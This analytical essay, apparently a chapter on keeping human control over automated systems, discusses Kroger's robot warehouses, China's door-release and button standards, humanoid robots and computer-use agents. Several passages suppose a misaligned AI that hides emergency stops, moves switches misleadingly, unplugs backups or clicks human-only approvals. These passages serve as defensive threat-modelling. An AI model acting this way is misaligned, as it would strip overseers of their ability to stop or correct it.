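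Higher prices can bring in more fitters, but not immediately, because people need training and factories need new tools. Capponi and colleagues find that supply networks that cope easily with moderate shocks can fail in rare large ones, when suppliers can't meet everyone's needs. They mention the computer chip shortage during the Covid-19 pandemic, which made used cars much more expensive in the United States. Old vans with steering wheels would presumably become expensive too if companies stopped trusting the AI that drives the new ones.

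However, Calvó López and Golub argue in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that a whole economy has more ways to adapt than a single firm does. They discuss Germany, which lost its Russian pipeline gas in 2022 and got through the winter without the industrial collapse some had predicted. Firms bought gas elsewhere, burned other fuels or imported products that take a lot of gas to make. Companies that lost an AI could also improvise, as long as the same AI didn't run most of the alternatives.

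### Kroger's robot warehouses

Kroger's automated fulfilment centres give some idea of how much specialized automation is worth when its owner no longer wants it. In 2018 Kroger agreed with Ocado to build as many as 20 of them in the United States, and eight opened, according to Calcbench's *Two Tales of Disclosing Automation Costs* (2026). The first began work in 2021. In late 2023 Kroger stopped building to see whether the existing centres performed well enough, Grocery Dive reported. They did not, and in January 2026 it closed three of the eight and cancelled a site in Charlotte, North Carolina.

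An analyst quoted by The Spokesman-Review blamed weak demand, since shoppers had returned to stores after the pandemic. Kroger's interim chief executive, Ronald Sargent, said the company had invested too little in stores because it had spent so much on projects such as the fulfilment centres, according to Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*.

The retreat led to a charge of $2.5 billion. Kroger paid Ocado about $350 million of this for the closures and the cancelled site. Most of the rest was a reduction in the value of Kroger's assets, including those at the five centres that stayed open. In February 2025 Kroger had valued its rights to use Ocado's equipment at $926 million. A year later it valued them at zero, although the five centres were still using the equipment.

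This suggests a specificity close to 100 percent for the robotic equipment, while the buildings presumably kept some of their value because other firms can use them. But the book value of zero is an accountant's estimate rather than a sale price. Weak demand for online groceries would also have made the equipment less attractive to other grocers, so a grid might sell for more if its owner gave it up because they didn't trust it. The technology still has buyers. Ocado Group (2026) announced a new centre for a European retailer in July 2026, though this customer ordered new equipment for a new site.

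Kroger shows that sunk costs do not always lock owners in. It shut three centres within five years of opening its first. It could recover little of the $2.5 billion whether it closed them or not, so the decision depended on the $350 million it still had to pay and the better results it expected afterwards. Kroger's *Fourth Quarter Highlights* puts the expected improvement in online operating profit at $400 million for 2026, though this comes from the whole review of the online business and not just from the closures. Investors were not alarmed, and the shares were up by less than 1 percent on the morning of the announcement in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kroger to Close Delivery Centers, Take $2.6 Billion Hit* (2025).

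Chain Store Age reported that Ocado expected to lose about $50 million in fees in 2026 because of the three closures. Kroger still paid roughly seven years' worth of those fees to leave, which a smaller company might not have been able to afford.

Kroger also had other ways to fill and deliver orders. It already offered pickup at about 2,400 supermarkets, where people can take goods off the shelves by hand, and it could pass more deliveries to companies such as Instacart and DoorDash. Ocado, which had no supermarkets of its own to fall back on, rebuilt its burnt-out warehouse at Andover as another grid.

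Above all, the centres were a commercial disappointment. Firms scrap specialized equipment quickly when it loses money, but a misaligned AI might run a warehouse very profitably. The warehouse's owner would then be like the grocer that loses $7.5 million a year by switching, and would have to give up a good business because of a danger that might mostly affect other people.

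## Rules that put mechanical door releases and buttons back into cars

Kroger closed three of its robot warehouses because business was disappointing. Cars with electronic door handles and large touchscreens have sold well, but carmakers are putting manual controls back into them. China has made mechanical door releases compulsory and plans to require some buttons too, and Europe's main crash-testing body gives points for both. This is an example of restoration, the return of a manual control that designers had removed.

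### How a car door can trap people

In an ordinary car door, pulling the handle moves a rod or cable that opens the latch. With an electronic latch, the handle or button only signals a computer, which runs a small motor to open the latch. The motor runs on the car's low-voltage battery, usually 12 volts, not the large battery that drives an electric car. Many of these cars also have outside handles that sit flush with the door to cut air resistance, and another motor pushes them out.

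A flat low-voltage battery or a wire cut in a crash can therefore disable a door even when the main battery is full. Drivers may get no warning. After a series of door failures in Tesla's Model Y, repair invoices showed that garages replaced the low-voltage batteries, but nobody reported a low-voltage warning before the doors failed, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla Model Y Door Lock Failures*.

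These cars usually have a manual release inside, but it helps only people who know about it and can reach it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that back-seat passengers in some Teslas have to remove a speaker cover and pull a cable. An owner might learn this from the manual, but a passenger who hasn't read it would have to guess, possibly in a car full of smoke, and a rescuer outside can't reach the cable. The cable meets one of the five conditions of operability, actuation, because it moves the latch without electricity, but it fails another, access.

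Several fatal fires drew attention to the problem. In November 2024, three college students died in a Tesla Cybertruck that crashed and burned in Piedmont, California, and two of the families later sued Tesla over its doors. In March 2025, three students died in a Xiaomi SU7 that hit a motorway barrier in Anhui, China. That October, bystanders in Chengdu tried and failed to open the doors of a burning Xiaomi by hand, and the driver died. The crashes were violent, so it is hard to say how many of the victims would have survived with ordinary door handles.

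### China's standard for door handles

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began work on a mandatory standard for car door handles on 8 May 2025, about six weeks after the Anhui crash, and released it on 28 January 2026. More than 40 companies and testing institutions took part, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details*. Li (2026), in *Concealed door handle ban to boost safety*, calls China the first country to ban concealed handles. Electronic handles remain legal as long as a mechanical release works too. A flush handle would apparently also pass if it always left room for a hand.

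Every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release both inside and outside. According to Gasgoo's *Officially Released! Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Door Handles Arrives*, the inside release must be in plain view, with a permanent marking at least 10 by 7 millimetres and instructions in letters at least 6 millimetres high. The outside handle must withstand a pull of 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person, without breaking. A hidden release cable would now be illegal even if it worked.

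The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers passenger cars and light commercial vehicles, according to All About Industries' *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*. Newly approved models have until 1 January 2028 to comply fully, and already approved models have until 1 January 2029, China Daily (2026) reported. About 60 percent of the 100 best-selling electric and plug-in models in China had hidden handles, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

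### American investigations and European ratings

The United States has so far treated the problem as a possible defect in particular cars. In September 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 174,290 Tesla Model Y cars from 2021 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces US Auto Safety Investigation Over Door Handles*, 2025). The agency had nine reports of outside handles that stopped working. Some parents could not reach children in the rear seat, and in four cases they broke a window (Fortune, 2025).

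Someone outside a Tesla that has lost power can open it by applying 12 volts from a separate power source, such as a spare battery with cables, to two points on the exterior. NHTSA remarked that owners may not know of this procedure or have the means to carry it out.

That December NHTSA began examining the inside releases of nearly 180,000 Model 3 cars from 2022, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA investigating Tesla Model 3 door releases following complaints*. A Georgia owner who reported being trapped in 2023 had petitioned the agency, calling the release "hidden, unlabeled, and not intuitive to locate during an emergency", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Faces NHTSA Probe Over Model 3 Emergency Door Handles* (2025).

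Unlike China's standard, a defect investigation can lead to a recall of cars that people already own. The cost would depend on the remedy. If a label for the inside release cost $5 per car, Tesla could label all 174,290 Model Ys for less than $1 million. If a mechanical outside release cost $300 per car in parts and labour, the total would be about $52 million. NHTSA might well accept a label, a better battery warning or both, which would leave the cars without a mechanical handle outside.

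In Europe, the pressure comes from Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Carmakers advertise these ratings, which have no legal force. Under Euro NCAP's *Rescue & Extrication Test and Assessment Protocol* (2026), testers lock an undamaged car, disconnect its low-voltage supply, wait two minutes and try to open the doors from inside. The way to open them must be easy and obvious. Cable loops, handles hidden under an armrest and anything behind a removable cover do not count. After a crash test, testers also cut the low-voltage supply, wait five minutes and open a door from outside.

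Opening the side doors is worth 9 of the 100 points for safety after a crash. A carmaker could give up some of those points and keep its hidden release, so the Chinese standard is much stricter.

### Buttons instead of touchscreens

China's plan to require buttons is less settled and may not be final. It revises a standard on the symbols for car controls, and Bačić reported in March 2026 that the draft adds requirements for physical controls and a transition period. Electrek reported in July that the ministry had made the rule final and that 19 functions would need physical controls from 1 July 2027. But Roepel (2026), in *China Is Ditching Touchscreens For Essential Controls In New Cars*, still called it a draft in September. AutoTechInsight's *China plans to mandate physical controls for specific vehicle functions* gave the starting date as 1 July 2026, probably by mistake, since later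 reports say the rule has yet to take effect. July 2027 is the best-supported date.

The list includes indicators, wipers, the horn, the gear selector, the windows and a switch to turn off an electric car's power. The ministry wants drivers to be able to work these controls without looking, and wants them to be more reliable, according to Internet Info Agency.

In 2022 the Swedish magazine Vi Bilägare timed drivers at 110 kilometres an hour as they did a few tasks, such as changing the temperature and resetting the trip computer. In a 17-year-old Volvo with buttons, the tasks took 10 seconds, or about 300 metres. In the slowest of the modern cars, they took 45 seconds, or nearly 1.4 kilometres. Volvo's C40, which has a touchscreen, needed less than 14 seconds, so a well-designed screen can come close to buttons for some tasks. These results are dated, because carmakers have changed their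 software many times since the test.

Newer figures look worse for touchscreens. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) reports that drivers in a Euro NCAP simulation took 1.2 seconds to switch on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 107 metres in the extra 3.5 seconds. The article doesn't name a Euro NCAP report or describe the test, so the finding that touchscreens are slower is more credible than the size of the difference.

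Euro NCAP has also included buttons in its 2026 ratings. Sur (2025), in *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026*, says that five stars will be harder to get without physical controls for core functions but still possible. The European Transport Safety Council writes in *Euro NCAP* that a top rating requires them. The scoring supports Sur. Safe driving is one of four areas worth 100 points each (Autocar India, *Euro NCAP announces 2026 protocol, introduces major updates*), and 5 of its points are for vehicle controls (Euro NCAP, *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol*, 2026). The indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency call and horn earn one point together, and only if all five have physical controls. A carmaker that moves the gear selector to the screen therefore loses one of the 100 points for safe driving.

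A physical button is also a weaker safeguard than a mechanical door release, because it may depend on the same computer as the touchscreen. Euro NCAP's definition of a physical control requires a moving part that drivers can find by touch and that lets them feel it has worked, but the definition doesn't cover the wiring behind the button. The power switch on China's list would be especially valuable if it cut the power directly instead of signaling a computer to do so.

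### Buttons that the automation can move

*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for physical controls on automated systems. It argues that menus separate what people do from what they see happen, which makes it harder for operators to understand a system and step in. One example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. Its steering and throttle controls were on touchscreens, and the crew lost track of what the controls were doing.

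The proposed remedy is a button, switch or knob that both a person and the automation can move, so its position always shows the state of the system. A light switch would flip by itself when the automation turned off the lights. A button that connects a generator to the grid would be stiff until the generator was synchronized with the grid, then easy to press. In a chemical plant close to its limits, the automation could open the cover over the emergency stop to draw the operators' attention to it.

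Controls that software can move or uncover would make a system more legible if people trusted it. They could be dangerous if people suspected the AI in charge, because software that can uncover an emergency stop can presumably also cover it. Goedicke and colleagues allow for controls that resist or hide when the system judges an action unsafe, so the system would gate people's access to them. A safer version would use motors that a person could overpower, like those in the motorised sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk. A switch could also mislead people if the AI moved it without changing anything in the machine. Goedicke and colleagues have a concept and early prototypes, but have yet to establish how well such controls work.

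### Why restoration was possible

The deaths gave regulators a reason that anyone could understand, because bystanders had pulled at the door of a burning car and could not open it. But the ministry justified the button rule mainly by distraction in general, so a dramatic accident may speed up a rule even if the rule doesn't require one.

The size of the Chinese market mattered too. Foreign carmakers that sell there will have to redesign their cars, as Michigan Public pointed out, and some may find it cheaper to fit the same doors everywhere. If only one carmaker gave up flush handles, it might lose a little range or some fashionable buyers, but the standard applies to its competitors too, so they gain no advantage over it. Premise 4 of the ratchet argument is that restoration costs more than any single owner will pay. Regulation gets around this because it doesn't depend on anyone volunteering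 to pay.

It also helped that the industry still knew how to make the part. The carmaker Geely, which helped lead the drafting, had opened its door-handle safety patents to the whole industry in 2025, according to 环球网's *《汽车车门把手安全技术要求》新国标发布 吉利联合主导起草* (2026). Geely presumably also had an interest in a standard it was well prepared to meet.

Gasgoo expects the standard to bring carmakers short-term costs but doesn't estimate them. If new door panels, tools and tests cost $15 million per model and the extra parts cost $20 per car, a model with 300,000 sales still to come would cost $70 more per car. A model with only 10,000 sales left would cost $1,520 more per car, and its maker might prefer to stop selling it. If a carmaker can wait until it replaces the model, it has to design new doors anyway, so the added cost falls to not much more than $20 per car. The transition period until 2029 therefore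 makes the standard much cheaper, but it also allows two more years of cars with the old handles.

### Escape and driving

A mechanical door release doesn't interfere with an electronic one, whereas a steering wheel within a passenger's reach could interfere with automated driving. The release takes up little space, and passengers need it in a driverless car as much as in any other. It also protects the people in the car, while much of the benefit of keeping manual driving controls would go to others. So it is not surprising that China is restoring door releases while NHTSA proposes to drop the brake pedal from cars without manual driving controls.

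Passengers who no longer trusted the AI running their car could use these releases to get out once it had stopped, but the releases would not let them drive it themselves.

Main controls can also be restored. In 2019, the US Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers after the McCain collision, which had killed ten sailors. The Navy was giving a better tool to crews who already steered the ships every day, whereas a robotaxi company restoring manual controls would also have to find drivers.

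Restoring even a part as small as a door release is slow. China's standard will not cover every new car until more than three and a half years after work on it began. A car sold in December 2028 could still have the old handles and, if it lasts 15 years, will be on the road until 2043. People who had to take over from an AI quickly would need to modify the vehicles they already had, which costs far more per vehicle than changing the next model.

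## Humanoid robots and AI agents that use human interfaces

China had to order carmakers to put mechanical door releases back. Other human controls may survive without any such rule, because machines use them too. An owner whose robots walk through doors and turn handles has a reason to keep the doors and handles. A software company whose customers send AI agents to fill in its web forms has a reason to keep the forms. This is incidental operability: people can still operate a system because its builders made the machines fit what people already use. The argument for it runs as follows:

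1. Existing buildings, tools and software suit people.
2. Building machines that fit them costs less than rebuilding everything around machines.
3. Owners take the cheaper option.
4. Human interfaces therefore survive automation.

If this is right, the ratchet argument loses much of its force, because it applies only to what owners redesign.

### Humanoids at work

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts a robot as humanoid if it looks like a person and works autonomously in an environment designed for people, even if it has no legs. By this definition, customers bought about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). In 2024, companies installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots and bought about 199,000 service robots for uses such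 as transport and cleaning.

Sales of humanoids are rising fast. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. But many humanoids do no productive work. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the robots sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies that use them to collect training data. Carmakers were running pilots with at most a few dozen robots per plant. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, puts the number actually working in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

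Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that carries plastic totes in warehouses. Nexithon Technologies reports that the company had three robots at its flagship customer and earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025. A person could match that rate of about 72 parts an hour.

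Many of the newest robots work among visitors. More than 300 AgiBot humanoids began working regularly at an indoor theme park in Zhuhai, China, on 24 September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026). Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. These deployments are weak evidence for incidental operability, because a theme park needs doors, lights and walkways for its visitors regardless of the robots it uses.

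### Old sites and new sites

Premise 2 is strong at an old site, where the building already suits human workers, but the designers of a new site can leave out the stairs, lighting and aisles.

Suppose a warehouse needs 100 humanoids at $300,000 each, roughly the price implied by an order for 1,000 of Agility's robots. A storage grid that does the same work costs $80 million, including its building, and an ordinary warehouse with aisles costs $60 million.

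| | Aisles and humanoids | Storage grid |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that already has the warehouse | $30 million | $80 million |
| Firm that has no building | $90 million | $80 million |

The firm with a warehouse should buy humanoids. The firm without one should build the grid unless humanoids cost less than $200,000 each, in which case a building with aisles is cheaper. The research firm SAG expects about 60,000 shipments and $1.6 billion in revenue in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. That is about $27,000 per robot, although the average presumably includes many small models that could not do warehouse work. Cheap, capable humanoids could therefore make aisles the cheaper choice at new sites too, which would help people who want to keep the option of taking over from the robots.

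The example leaves out speed, which favours the grid. So far, wheeled and fixed machines dominate purpose-built sites. AutoStore has about 70,000 robots on its grids, nearly twice the number of humanoids that Counterpoint counted in nine months. Most of those humanoids are not in warehouses.

Even a building full of humanoids need not suit people in every respect:

| Feature | Person | Legged humanoid | Wheeled robot | Grid robot |
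|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles | Needs them | Needs them | Usually needs them | Doesn't need them |
| Stairs | Can use them | Can use them | Needs a ramp or lift | Doesn't need them |
| Lighting | Needs it | Depends on its sensors | Depends on its sensors | Doesn't need it |
| Heating, toilets, fresh air | Needs them | Doesn't need them | Doesn't need them | Doesn't need them |

Most of the features that a humanoid can do without are cheap to restore. Workers can bring lamps, coats and portable toilets with them, but a building without aisles would need a new layout. Some automated warehouses keep oxygen levels low to prevent fires, and the owner would have to ventilate such a building before people could work full shifts there.

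Robot makers also build robots with wheels instead of legs. UBTECH's new factory in Liuzhou, China, can build more than 10,000 robots a year, including both kinds, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). A customer with flat floors can choose wheels without making the site harder for people to operate by hand, since flat floors suit people too.

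### How an agent uses a screen

In software, the counterpart of a humanoid is a computer-use agent, an AI model that operates programs through the screen. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, tested dozens of configurations of such agents, which work in a loop:

1. The agent receives a task and a picture of the screen.
2. It responds with an action, such as typing some words or clicking at particular coordinates.
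3. Other software carries out the action and, typically after 2 or 3 seconds, returns a new picture.
4. The agent repeats this until it considers the task complete or reaches a limit.

An agent can also use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands through which one program controls another. The Decoder's *Microsoft finds API agents are faster but GUI agents more flexible* explains that an API agent might schedule an event with a single function call, while a screen agent opens the calendar, finds the right page and fills in the form. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for offering such commands to AI models as "tools".

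Many important programs have no complete API. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a screen agent can reach old and proprietary software without a custom connection. But a click is less precise than a command because its effect depends on the window layout, the timing and which field is active.

When researchers introduced OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop tasks, in 2024, the best agent completed about 12 percent of them and people completed 72 percent. The best agents now score 91.6 percent, according to Aggarwal and colleagues, though this includes partial credit and comes from a sample of 50 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that score, taking about two minutes and costing 11 cents per task. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 75 percent, taking 15 minutes and costing $7.39 per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that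 the model scored 72.6 percent in a different set-up, at roughly 40 minutes per task, so the times depend heavily on how the test is run.

### Screens compared with commands

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 440 desktop tasks to do either through the screen or through commands. The screen agents did better at first, largely because the commands did not cover everything the tasks required. The command agents did better after the researchers added the missing commands, but that result is an upper bound because the researchers used the scoring rules to find what was missing. The models tested are now several months old.

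In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested newer models on four tasks, such as finding a destination in a simulated building. The models' scores with screens and with APIs were within four points of each other on every task.

In Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, an agent had to find a customer's latest pending order in an admin program, approve the customer's reviews and mark the order as delivered. Using the screen, it approved only one of four reviews because it didn't scroll down to the others. It finished the job only after the testers wrote it a 14-step guide. Reflex, which sells a tool that generates APIs, ran the successful screen test only three times.

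| Test | Screen | Commands or API |
|---|---|---|
| 440 desktop tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | 59.1% | 48.2%, or 69.3% with the missing commands |
| Finding a place in a simulated building (Aggarwal and Welleck) | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| One admin task (Reflex) | 17 minutes, 551,000 input tokens | 20 seconds, 12,000 input tokens |

Working through screens no longer makes agents much less accurate, but it still adds time and expense. Customers usually pay by the token, a unit of text or images that a model processes. Better models will make each step cheaper, but Reflex argues that the interface determines how many steps there are. The software's speed also matters. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next picture to less than 30 milliseconds, some pictures arrived before the program had opened the window the agent had asked for. The agent then had to wait and look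 again, so the shorter delay could make the whole task take longer.

Reflex recommends screen agents for programs that a company can't modify and APIs for those it builds itself, which is much the same as the distinction between old and new sites.

### Building the web for agents

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that websites should have a separate interface for AI agents. A screenshot leaves out the contents of closed menus. The page's code includes them, but can run to more than a million tokens, so a 20-step task could cost about $40 at the prices of the time. Ordinary APIs offer fewer actions than the page does. An interface for agents could give them only the information they need, and could put agents in a queue so that they don't slow the site down for people.

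One of the proposal's six principles is that people keep control, so a user should be able, for example, to pause an agent and change its task. Lù and colleagues also want a site to be able to give agents fewer powers than it gives people. The proposal adds an interface for agents and does not call for removing the one people use. A website can serve both, unlike a warehouse, which can't easily hold aisles and a grid in the same space.

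Some companies have started to move in this direction. In April 2026 Salesforce, whose software many firms use to keep customer records, introduced Headless 360 and announced that "Everything on Salesforce is now an API, MCP tool, or CLI command" (Salesforce). A CLI command is one that a user types as text. In August the company extended this to all its main cloud products, according to クラウド Watch's *Salesforce、AIエージェントとの連携に向けた「Headless 360」の拡張を発表* (2026). People can still use the screens. PPC Land describes the change as removing the browser as the *mandatory* interface, and Enterprise AI World's *Salesforce Unveils Headless 360, Removes Browser Requirements* mentions a new layer for displaying interactions.

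*The Buyer Has No Hands* (Bartak, 2026) describes Orbyt Intelligence, a salary-data service designed for customers that are AI agents. These customers need no login page or dashboard, and there are no individual users to bill.

Manual control is much easier to restore in software without a screen than in a storage grid. A programmer can type commands to an API directly, or build a simple form on top of it, perhaps in a day. Lack of a valid key or of documentation that people can follow is more likely to stop them.

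Agents' habits may also slow the move away from screens. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) finds that agents with access to both a screen and tools often don't use the tools. Developers could train this habit away, so it is a weak reason to expect screens to last.

### Taking the work back

A door or web form that stays in place preserves two of the five conditions of operability, access and actuation, and usually a third, legibility. It is less certain to preserve permission, because a company that replaces its clerks with agents may cancel the clerks' accounts. The vendor would then have to issue new ones before people could use the form again.

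Pace is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose a retailer's staff used to process 1,000 updates a day, each like the one in Reflex's test. At 5 minutes per update and six productive hours a day, this took 14 people. With agents that need 20 seconds per update, the retailer grows to 20,000 updates a day, which five agents running around the clock can handle. People could still use the same form, but the retailer would need 278 of them to keep up.

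Humanoids cause less of a problem here, as long as they are no faster than people. If 100 humanoids work 20 hours a day at half a person's speed, 125 people on eight-hour shifts can replace them. That could change if robots become faster, or if owners fill the shelves with 40-kilogram boxes because people no longer have to lift them.

Interfaces that both people and machines can use also create a risk if the AI is misaligned. A humanoid that can use a door handle can also reset an emergency stop, close a valve or unplug a backup computer. Hardwired switches protect people from an AI that can only send signals, but not from one that controls a humanoid. Similarly, an agent that can use any screen can click "Approve" in a dialog box meant for a person. The system's owner would have to keep the most important switches in a locked room and require a physical key or token for important approvals.

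### How long human interfaces will last

People will probably keep the incidental ability to operate systems by hand in places that people visit and at old sites, but eventually lose it where volumes are high and the owner can rebuild. If firms replace 3 percent of their old warehouses each year, more than half will still be standing after 20 years, but fast-growing firms will do most of their work in new warehouses.

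The electrification of factories is a discouraging precedent, because factories kept their old shafts and belts when they first installed motors but removed them in the redesign that followed. Unlike a motor, which could never do everything a worker did, a cheap humanoid might be so versatile that designers see little point in a building designed specially for robots.

The first new warehouses designed for large humanoid fleets will show whether incidental operability is likely to last. It may last if their designers include lit aisles and shelves within a person's reach. If humanoids go mostly into old buildings while grids fill the new ones, it will fade as the old buildings close.

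In software, the main warning sign is that agents can do things through the API that people can't do on the screen. Customers can check for this by picking 20 API commands at random and asking an employee to do the same things by hand. If the number the employee can't do rises from one release to the next, the screen is becoming a display for monitoring the agents.
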